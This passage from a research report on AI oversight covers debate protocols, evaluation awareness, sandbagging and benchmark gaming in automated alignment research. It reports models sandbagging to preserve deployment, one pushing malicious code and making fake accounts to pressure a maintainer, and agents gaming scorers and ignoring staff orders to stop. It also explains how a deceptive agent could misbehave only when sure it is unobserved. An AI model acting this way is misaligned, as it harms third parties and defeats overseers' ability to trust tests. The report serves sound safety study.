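Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority. An argument with *n* parts that must all be true has a ρ of *n*. If the debate goes through *d* levels of subclaims, the opponent exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing the claim. Checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgments if each claim had 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

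The ρ of a safety claim depends on how the coding agent's maker words it. "No step in this run was unsafe" is true only if all 2,000 steps were safe, so its ρ is 2,000. "At least one of these three backups works" has a ρ of 1 if the agent says that all three work, because the claim is false only if all three are broken, and checking any one of them would then expose the false report. Demanding claims of the second kind would make deception easier to catch, but a working backup does not prevent harms such as leaked data.

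Both protocols also rely on humans to judge the smallest subclaims correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this holds in safety research, where a subclaim might be that a certain experiment is relevant to how a new model will behave. Experts can disagree about such a subclaim as much as about the original question.

### Accurate statements with another purpose

Soundness covers only the claim under review. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with many different sets of accurate statements, and can choose among them for reasons of its own. In their example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe could prove it while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked to consider.

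In one existing debate protocol, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and an opponent can challenge any that are off by more than a set tolerance. An analysis of the protocol found that a debater could slant every report by less than this tolerance with almost no effect on its chance of winning. The information it passed to the judge through these slanted reports would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

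A partial remedy is to let the opponent also challenge a steady drift over many rounds. When the claim is true, an honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a large enough steady slant wins less than 1%. Looking back over four times as many rounds halves the smallest slant that the opponent can detect, but gives the judge more to check. The remedy limits only the kind of slant that the analysis covers, and the analysis is entirely mathematical, with no experiments on language models.

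An engineer could therefore be right to approve every change an agent makes and still form a false idea of something else, such as how much supervision the agent needs.

### Errors that training selects

Bowkis and colleagues describe a case that falls between honest mistakes and deception. Nobody intends to deceive, but training the agent on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers catch and leaves alone, or even rewards, the ones they miss. The remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers are bad at noticing.

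Suppose the maker trains its agent on the engineer's decisions, and this removes nine-tenths of the ordinary faults but none of the combination faults, which the engineer almost never penalized. The table compares the same amount of work before and after the training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | 960 | 96 |
| Combination faults | 40 | 40 |
| Faults the engineer catches | 950 | 96 |
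| Faults the engineer misses | 50 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 71% |

The training helped somewhat, since fewer faults now get past the engineer. But the engineer also finds only a tenth as many as before, which makes the agent look far better than it is. If the maker still believed the engineer catches 95% of faults, it would estimate that about 5 had been missed, when the true number is 40. If the training had rewarded combination faults because they made the work look tidier, the number missed could have risen.

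Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers may miss some AI mistakes because no human would make them, so reviewers do not look for them. For example, a research agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. Reviewers may also have to hurry through large volumes of AI-written work. Bowkis and colleagues give arguments for these claims but no measurements.

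An agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone can still make errors much like those a deceptive agent would choose. To measure how many errors go undetected, developers need an auditor whose decisions have never been used to train the agent.

### Defenses against altered images

Research on image recognition shows what happens when someone designs tests against a particular defense. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a program misidentify it. By 2018 researchers had proposed many defenses against such images, and their papers usually included tests against known attacks.

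Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and that were claimed to hold even against an attacker with full access to the system. Seven of them kept the usual attacks from finding harmful changes to an input, but such changes still existed. With tests designed for this weakness, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. They stayed within the limits each paper had set on the attacker, so the original tests had been inadequate by the papers' own standards.

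One of the other two defenses trained the program on altered images from the start. Under attack, the program still correctly identified 47% of the images in a standard set. Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated the original paper's claims about this defense. Their study left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs.

They also noted that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. They listed five warning signs that a defense has the shared weakness, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that some defenses with the weakness do not show the signs, so the checklist cannot prove that a defense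 is sound.

Anyone who trusted the original tests would have been wrong about seven of nine defenses. That rate comes from one conference in one year and may not apply to the oversight of AI agents. An attacker with full access to an image program can try as many changes as it likes before choosing one, while a coding agent usually cannot practice against its reviewer. But training the agent on the reviewer's decisions gives it something close to that practice.

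### Whether worst-case tests are too severe

Some would object that models that do not deliberately deceive do not need a test designed for those that do. Bowkis and colleagues observe that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive. A worst-case standard also leads the debate protocols to reject some true claims, and may lead the schedule procedure to reject most good schedules.

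Another drawback is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to give answers that are easier to check. In a 2024 experiment that Kim and Lee describe, a model trained to give answers that a weaker model could check solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80%. Part of this loss may be avoidable. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and a second to make its solutions easier to check by rewriting them. The pair solved 56.9% of the test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained in a way similar to the 2024 experiment. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

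The objection is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. Suppose the maker thinks a faulty change has a 1% chance of coming from a deceptive agent. At the earlier catch rates, the engineer would miss 5.9% of faulty changes overall, only slightly more than the 5% for accidents alone. But if a deliberate fault did 100 times as much harm as an accidental one, deliberate faults would account for about 95% of the expected harm from missed faults. For work on a live database, the maker would have good reason to test the review against the worst case.

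This calculation depends heavily on the 1%, and the tickets are little help in choosing that figure. An agent that wanted to deceive and could tell a trial from real work might have produced the same 200 clean tickets.

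## Agents that can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is taking a test rather than doing real work. It can make a trial's results misleading even when the tasks match the target deployment exactly. The maker of the coding agent could test it on real server jobs, using copies of the real servers, and the agent might still behave well only because it recognized the test.

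The hard trial described earlier would be much less informative if agents could recognize it. Good schemes passed it with probability 0.70 and bad ones with probability 0.10. Suppose that under 80% of bad schemes the agent recognizes the trial and then does as well as it would under a good scheme. Bad schemes then pass with probability 0.58 (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10), and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 7 to 1.2. A pass raises the probability that the scheme is good from 30% to 34% instead of 75%, no more than a pass on the easy trial did.

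Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It makes tests of dangerous abilities less reliable, because repeated failures put an upper limit on a model's chance of success only if the model was trying. It can also make an oversight scheme look better than it is. If the model playing the attacker deliberately writes weak backdoors, the reviewer will catch more of them than it would in real use. The online overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Meta's model Muse Spark named Apollo in its written reasoning, called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (traps that tempt a model to misbehave), and sandbagged to preserve its deployment.

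Recognizing a test can also raise an agent's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore separates recognizing a test, saying so in written reasoning (verbalizing), and acting on that recognition. A trial is misleading only when the model acts on the recognition, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

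### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Testers can make a trial more realistic by copying real files, requests and tool responses. Some alignment researchers argue that one difference will always remain, which they call the safe-to-dangerous shift:

1. A test of a model that nobody trusts yet must leave it unable to cause serious harm.
2. Useful real work gives the model some power to cause harm.
3. A capable model could detect this difference, however realistic the rest of the test is.

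If all three premises hold, a deceptive model can pass every test and misbehave later, even if it can't always tell a test from real use. It can behave well in every unclear case and misbehave only when it has identified a real opportunity with high confidence.

Testers try to ensure that tests can't cause real harm, but they sometimes fail. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Its own environment had not met this requirement in July. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs affected real people and organizations. In the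 most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted, and it no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. Better containment makes tests more reliably harmless, which gives a model one more way to recognize them.

The second premise is a matter of degree. A ticket in a live codebase is real work, but the engineer's review limits the damage. The maker could make the change from safe to dangerous harder to detect by extending the agent's powers in small steps, so that no single step marks it. Each step would still add some risk, though, and a patient agent could wait for a later one. An agent that had spent three weeks running servers and seeing customers respond would also have better grounds for thinking the work was real than a short test could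 provide.

Evidence from current models on the third premise is mixed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the AISI incident in simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is not yet good at detecting real danger, but that mistake can lead it to do harm without any plan to deceive.

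Testing the third premise directly would require deploying the untrusted model. Researchers can instead compare the model's behavior in a fake test and a fake deployment, but both are tests. A model that recognized both as tests would behave well in each, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell a test from real use.

One reply to the argument is that real use also looks artificial. *AIs will be used in "unhinged" configurations*, an online essay, gives examples such as coding agents run overnight on the same prompt, repeated until the task is done, and system prompts with warnings in capital letters. A model that took oddness as the sign of a test would often be wrong. This is a good reason to include odd situations in tests, but it doesn't answer the argument, which is about the power to do harm rather than how the task looks. The essay also points to the danger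 that models may treat real situations as unreal. They sometimes refuse to believe that recent events happened, and earlier research found that they comply more readily with harmful requests when the consequences seem unreal.

Another reply is that an agent unsure whether it is being tested may behave well in both tests and real use. Suppose an agent would gain 1 unit by stealing data in real use and lose 20 if it tried this in a test. It gains on average from stealing only if the chance of a test is below 1 in 21, or about 5%, by its own estimate. Testers can exploit this by making some tests look like excellent opportunities. This deters only an agent that weighs consequences and has something to lose, and it stops working once the agent is confident that the opportunity is real.

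### How often models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement, with 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including chats and coding sessions. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well for one could work badly for another.

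The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Random guessing gives 0.5. The models' scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, so models released since the study probably do better.

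An agent that tells tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89 makes many errors, but it could still deceive its testers by being cautious. Suppose its scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, and it misbehaves only when a score is above a threshold that one test in 1,000 would exceed. It would have an 82% chance of completing 200 test tickets without an unsafe act, and would misbehave in about 9% of real jobs. With an AUROC of 0.76, it would misbehave in about 2% of real jobs.

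Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what the models would notice unprompted, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. The model that produced a transcript also mattered, as all the models compared on this point found sessions written by Claude more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

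How often models mention being tested varies widely between settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in under 5% of cases in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates, but warns that models may be aware of a test without saying so. Rates are high in other settings. Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a recorded talk, describes a short training run in which the rate rose even though the researchers had first removed the examples that mentioned tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

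Developers can look for unspoken awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results of this method from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript of a behavioral audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that scored 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

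According to the post, the system card gives little idea of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behavior. That criticism is fair, because the choices behind the 43% could be trivial or could be the reason the model passed. Anthropic reported that the internals of the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

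### What happens when recognition changes

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this on a task that offered an easy way to cheat, adding one line to the prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If an agent like Fable 5.2 recognized a trial as clearly as if it had been told, the trial would understate its cheating by a factor of about five. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one task, using the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments.

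Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the correct purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. The other experiment used different models and tasks, but the two results may agree more than they seem to, because its line about measuring "agent behaviour" also hints at the test's purpose.

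Hsu and Arnesen also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six of their models behaved worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. An agent that mistakes a test for a measure of persistence, for example, might bypass a restriction that it would follow in real use. Some of the gap could have another cause, since the real decisions were not identical to the test cases. Still, recognizing a test can make an agent look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

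Other researchers alter the recognition itself, by editing a model's written reasoning or by steering, which means changing its internal activity directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes the findings, which vary widely:

- Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering changed safety-related behavior, but by different amounts and in different directions across models.
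- Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly.
- Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects from similar edits on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

Steering may not completely remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. To check, researchers trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) to its code in tests but not in deployment. When they steered it toward deployment, it added the hints less often. The model also sometimes wrote the hints without mentioning a test, so its written reasoning did not reliably show whether it had recognized one. A habit that researchers have trained into a model on purpose may be easier to suppress than one that arose in ordinary training.

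Without such experiments, better test results could come from either improved training or models recognizing the test. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about which explanation accounts for newer models' better behavior, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

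### Answers about a scenario and actions in it

Many safety tests never let the model act. They describe a situation in a few sentences and ask what the model would do, often with a list of options. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model does. The agent runs the model inside a scaffold, software that feeds it information, carries out its commands and often gives it memory. They identify four differences:

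- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the facts that matter, while an agent has to find them among much else.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options. An agent builds its own course of action from small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one answer, whereas an agent sees the results of each step and adapts.
- **Internal processing.** The scaffold prompts the model to plan and gives it stored information from earlier work.

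In one example, a questionnaire states that a model's company will replace it tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent actually in that position would receive lunch plans, office chat, a fire safety policy and, somewhere among them, an email about a model update. Nothing it received would mention copying or present the situation as a moral choice.

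Their most direct evidence comes from studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat, but agents built on the same models often carried them out. In another study, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They also cite a scaffold that raised a model's success at an arithmetic game from about 7% to as much as 74%. This result shows that a scaffold can change what a model is able to do, but it is weaker evidence about what the model is inclined to do.

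The argument doesn't require deception or evaluation awareness, because a model could answer sincerely and still predict its own behavior badly. Järviniemi and colleagues found something close to this in Mythos 5, which often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Psychologists check questionnaires against what people do, and someone could similarly check a model's answers against its actions as an agent in the same situations. Until then, the maker should give little weight to its agent's assurance that it would never disable a log. The same doubt applies to safety training based on short written answers, since the agent must apply what it learned from them when it works with tools.

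### Why toy settings are easy to recognize

Toy tasks are convenient because mistakes are harmless and the answers are known, but these features can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. The questions in *EvalDetectBench* include whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone and whether the person asking already seems to know what a good answer looks like. For a toy demonstration, the answer is no to the first question and yes to the second.

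Toy scenarios are often crude. In one prompt from MASK, a published honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the president's question about a security breach with a yes or no. METR's reviewers of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 noted that they learn less from artificial honeypots that a model can recognize. They rated themselves "Uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

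More realistic tasks may only partly solve the problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify transcripts from two tests based on realistic software and office work. It classed at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind each task, but more than 89% when asked where the same transcripts came from. Replaying recorded real requests would remove some of the clues, but not the difference between what the agent can damage in a test and in real use.

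Some toy results don't depend on whether an agent can recognize a test. The digit game used only a search program, which could not recognize anything. If its assumptions hold, a proven bound on soundness also applies whether or not the producer recognizes that it is in a test. Unsafe behavior in a recognizable test is still informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

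The maker could check its trial by telling the agent, on half of the tickets, that they are part of a safety test and what the test measures. The tickets should include tasks on which the agent sometimes misbehaves, such as impossible ones, because the comparison reveals little if the agent behaves well on both halves. A difference between the halves would show that the agent's conduct depends on what it believes about the test. If there is no difference, the agent may behave the same either way, or it may have recognized the test without being told.

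## Methods tuned to the test they were developed on

A test score can be misleading even when the agent doesn't know it is being tested, because the developer may use the score to choose among versions of the agent. Suppose the developer tries many versions on the same 200 tickets and keeps the one with the highest score. That score depends partly on how good the version is and partly on luck, and the more versions the developer tries, the more luck is likely to have raised the highest score.

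### The best of many noisy tries

Suppose the maker plants 100 faults in its tickets and uses them to compare different instructions for an AI reviewer. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 80% of such faults on average, whatever its instructions. Scores will range from about 72% to 88% because chance affects which faults it notices. The table gives the average score of the highest-scoring instructions.

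| Versions tried | Average score of the best version | Its expected score on new faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 86% | 80% |
| 100 | 89% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 80% |

A rerun would expose this kind of luck, but a version can also score well because it suits quirks of the test. If many of the planted faults happen to involve dates, a version whose instructions mention dates will do well on every rerun but may do no better than other versions on the servers.

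Suppose the versions do differ in real quality, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 points, while fit to the test's quirks and luck each have a standard deviation of 4. If the three are independent and follow bell curves, the best of 100 versions will score about 15 points above the average. Less than 2 of those points come from real quality, and nearly 7 each come from quirks and luck. On a rerun of the same test, the winner would lose the points that came from luck and lead by about 8, and most of that lead would disappear on a different test. The winner is still the maker's best choice, but its score greatly overstates its quality.

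Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a pass on the hard trial, which a bad scheme passed only one time in ten. Suppose the maker tries ten variants of one scheme and announces a pass if any of them succeeds. If the variants pass or fail independently and no change makes a bad scheme good, a bad scheme will pass at least once 65% of the time, and a good one almost always will. The likelihood ratio falls from 7 to about 1.5, so the maker's belief that the scheme is good should rise from 30% to 40% instead of 75%. Readers can make this correction only if they know how many variants the maker tried.

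AI agents that do research can make many attempts, and some learn to exploit noise in the scoring. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an August 2026 post from the AI safety organization Arcadia Impact, describes teams of Claude agents competing for the top score on a leaderboard. In one run, language models graded drafts of a blog post, and the same content scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents began resubmitting identical drafts, hoping for a lucky grade, and continued after the staff told them to stop. After about 150 submissions, the draft had barely changed.

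The task also required the agents to argue for a fixed conclusion, which Arcadia Impact thinks may have encouraged the behavior. In its most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They could no longer improve their score on the official test, so they designed harder tests and produced a useful result.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

In two experiments at Anthropic, agents developed safety methods by repeated testing. The first concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model provides the training labels for a stronger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced this set-up. The weak model stands for people, and the strong model stands for a future AI system more capable than they are. Researchers hope the strong model will learn the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

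Researchers measure success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (accuracy of the strong model trained on weak labels − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak model's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and a negative PGR means it did worse. With a gap of 20 points, each percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

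PGR is based on average accuracy, so it does not show where the remaining errors fall. The errors that matter most for oversight are confident mistakes on cases the teacher cannot judge, and *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that a strong model can come to make exactly these mistakes.

### Nine agents and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) on AI agents that looked for better ways to do this training. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion, and both came from the openly available Qwen family. The two models had to judge which of two chat responses was better.

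Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared findings and code. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

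The agents could not see the correct labels for the test questions, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "a validation set", meaning data researchers use to choose among methods. Limiting submissions prevented abuse only when the agents were allowed around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

The agents found several shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted:

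- They trained with many random seeds (the starting numbers that determine chance events in training), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.
- They changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label.
- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher.
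- On coding problems, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right.

Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified these entries. The usual safeguard, testing on questions that are harder than the training data or come from different sources, would have missed some of them. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on those questions, presumably because the patterns were the same. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to game, and held back mathematics and coding to test whether the resulting methods worked there too.

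Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports how two methods performed on mathematics and code after only their settings were adjusted for the new subjects. The winning method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, and those were much poorer for code.

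### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat comparisons. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This figure is not a PGR, so it cannot be compared directly with the small models' scores.

Some press coverage misidentified the method tested in production. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, for example, reported that the winning method had failed there. The mistake probably comes from Anthropic's summary, which says that the trial used the agents' "most effective method". According to the technical post, the trial used a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. The post describes no production trial of the winning method, which had scored 0.97. The trial is still a warning,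 since the method it tested had scored more than three times the human baseline but produced no clear gain in production.

The method that Wen and colleagues tried corrects the weak teacher's labels before training:

1. It asks the strong model, in several wordings, which response is better, and records how strongly the model prefers one.
2. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example.
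3. It combines the two by Bayes' rule to produce new labels.
4. It trains the strong model on those labels, then repeats the estimate with the trained model's answers.

Suppose the teacher chooses response A and is right 70% of the time on such examples. If the strong model gives response B a 90% chance of being better, the combined chance that A is better is only 21%, and the label changes to B. If the strong model gives B just 55%, the combined chance for A is 66%, and the label stays A. Wen and colleagues think this is what went wrong with Sonnet 4, whose preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they asked only for a one-word choice and didn't let the model reason first.

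That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They also conclude more broadly that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data on which the agents developed them. The two explanations are compatible, since a model's strength and clear preferences are such features.

### Ten kinds of alignment failure

In the August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A later version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

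Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. They optimized three to five benchmarks (standard tests) at once. The score for each benchmark was the percentage by which the new training closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers). A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%. One that closed 90%, 90% and 0% would score zero, so agents could not score well by improving on only one benchmark.

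Chen and colleagues tried the agents' methods on a second, larger model. The table shows the best method for each failure and how much larger that model was.

| Failure | Methods tried | Safety gap closed | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | 1.8× |
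| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination (claims that the source does not support) | 200 | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs) | 221 | 26% | 2× |

The percentages come from the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing, and Chen and colleagues note that picking the best of about 150 methods biases the percentages upward. The same bias affects a comparison with 28 human safety researchers, in which the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that the humans worked on. The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing a score.

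The tests on new material are more informative. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks were similar to the ones in the search, such as new games from the same collection, while others used quite different tasks. The gains also held on the larger models. But for that test, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method that did best on the unseen benchmark, then measured it on the same benchmark with a larger model.

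No such selection affected the results from Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another and a judge scores the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The selected methods made the models safer on almost every failure and conversation length. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
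|---|---|---|
| Original model, no new training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method did about as well in the audit as the winner, so most of the later benchmark gains brought little or no improvement there. Tuning to the benchmarks would produce this pattern. But the small models might also have been close to the safest behavior they could learn, or safety might still have been improving too slowly to show up with only four methods per failure. Chen and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

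### A stronger model and the limits of the study

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

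The agent developed its data on the same checkpoint it was tested on, using Petri scores to choose among its attempts, and the 65% is also a Petri score. The result shows that the search works on a large model, but it doesn't test whether a method found on small models carries over to one, so it isn't the production success that the April study lacked. The 65% and 72% also cover only the ten failures in the study, while a released model has to behave well in many other ways.

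A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the model that reviewed proposals; some transcripts fell into more than one group. None of these attempts became a reported method, and only one, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents tended to reveal it in their written reasoning. Agents that tried harder to hide it could be harder to catch.

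The check for lost abilities was loose. A method failed only if the model's score on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following fell by more than chance could explain. For instruction-following, that meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

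The evaluation also did not test whether the safety gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The approach needs a benchmark, so it cannot address failures too new or too rare for anyone to have built one.

### Why the later methods carried over

Comparing the two studies is difficult because so many things changed between them.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Tests guiding the search | One chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks per failure |
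| What agents submitted | Predictions, without limit | A trained model, one per round |
| Review before scoring | None described | A model checked each method's code |
| Tests on new material | Mathematics, code and one production trial | Unseen benchmarks, audits and larger models |
| Largest change of model | From 4 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4 | From 3 to 14 billion parameters |

The evidence is strongest for the number of benchmarks, because Chen and colleagues varied it within their own set-up. When a team optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. They then gave three teams a different jailbreak benchmark each, and the teams proposed 1,188 methods in total. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning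 methods' average change on unseen tests was close to zero.

A single score can also reward the wrong behavior. On two of the three jailbreak benchmarks, the methods with the largest gains made the model refuse many harmless requests, and they failed a separate check. In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 on a 100-point scale but failed this check, and the best submission that passed scored 22.

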